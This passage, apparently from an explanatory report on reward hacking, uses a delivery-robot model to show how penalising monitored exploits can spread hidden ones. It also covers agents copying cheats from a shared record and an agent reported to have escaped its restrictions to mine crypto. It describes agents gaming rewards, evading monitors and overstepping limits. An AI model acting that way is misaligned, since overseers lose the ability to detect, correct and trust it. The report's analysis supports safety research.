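Using the monitor's findings as a penalty is riskier, because it can remove the exploits the monitor catches while those it misses spread. Suppose the monitor catches 70 percent of the robot's drive-pasts and engineers set their reward to 0. The exploit now earns 0.3 on average, which is less than a normal delivery, so it becomes rarer. But if the robot sometimes drives past behind a lorry, where the monitor never detects it, that version still earns 1. Even if it starts at one attempt in 100,000, it reaches half of all attempts in 58 updates. A monitor that only alerts people doesn't favour hidden exploits in this way, but somebody has to find and correct the cause of each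 alert.

In a team of agents, detection may also come too late to stop a cheat from spreading. Vaid changed only the label on a cheat in the shared record and found that most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Deleting a cheat from the record before other agents read it looks safer than marking it as wrong.

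### Training data on safe conduct

ROME's developers also created new training data by hiding security problems in ordinary tasks. For example, they nudged the agent to change protected system files as a quick way to finish a programming job. They then produced example solutions that avoided the problem and planned to use them in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the team had also tightened the model's restrictions. The account of the incident in *Let It Flow* doesn't give violation rates before and after these changes, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

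Another programme provides more direct evidence. OpenAI reported that using RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic situations improved behaviour in many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models and their own data. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, which did better after training in subject areas it had not trained on and was harder to talk into a harmful role. The effect was much weaker in two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for these models, or that the models had less room to improve.

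Such training mainly changes how likely the agent is to try an exploit. If it cuts the robot's rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the robot will need a million attempts on average to discover the trick, instead of 10,000. But if the sensor still rewards driving past, the exploit then takes over in the simple model after 69 updates instead of 46. The training delays the discovery much more than it slows the takeover, so engineers need to find and repair the faulty sensor before the robot discovers the trick.
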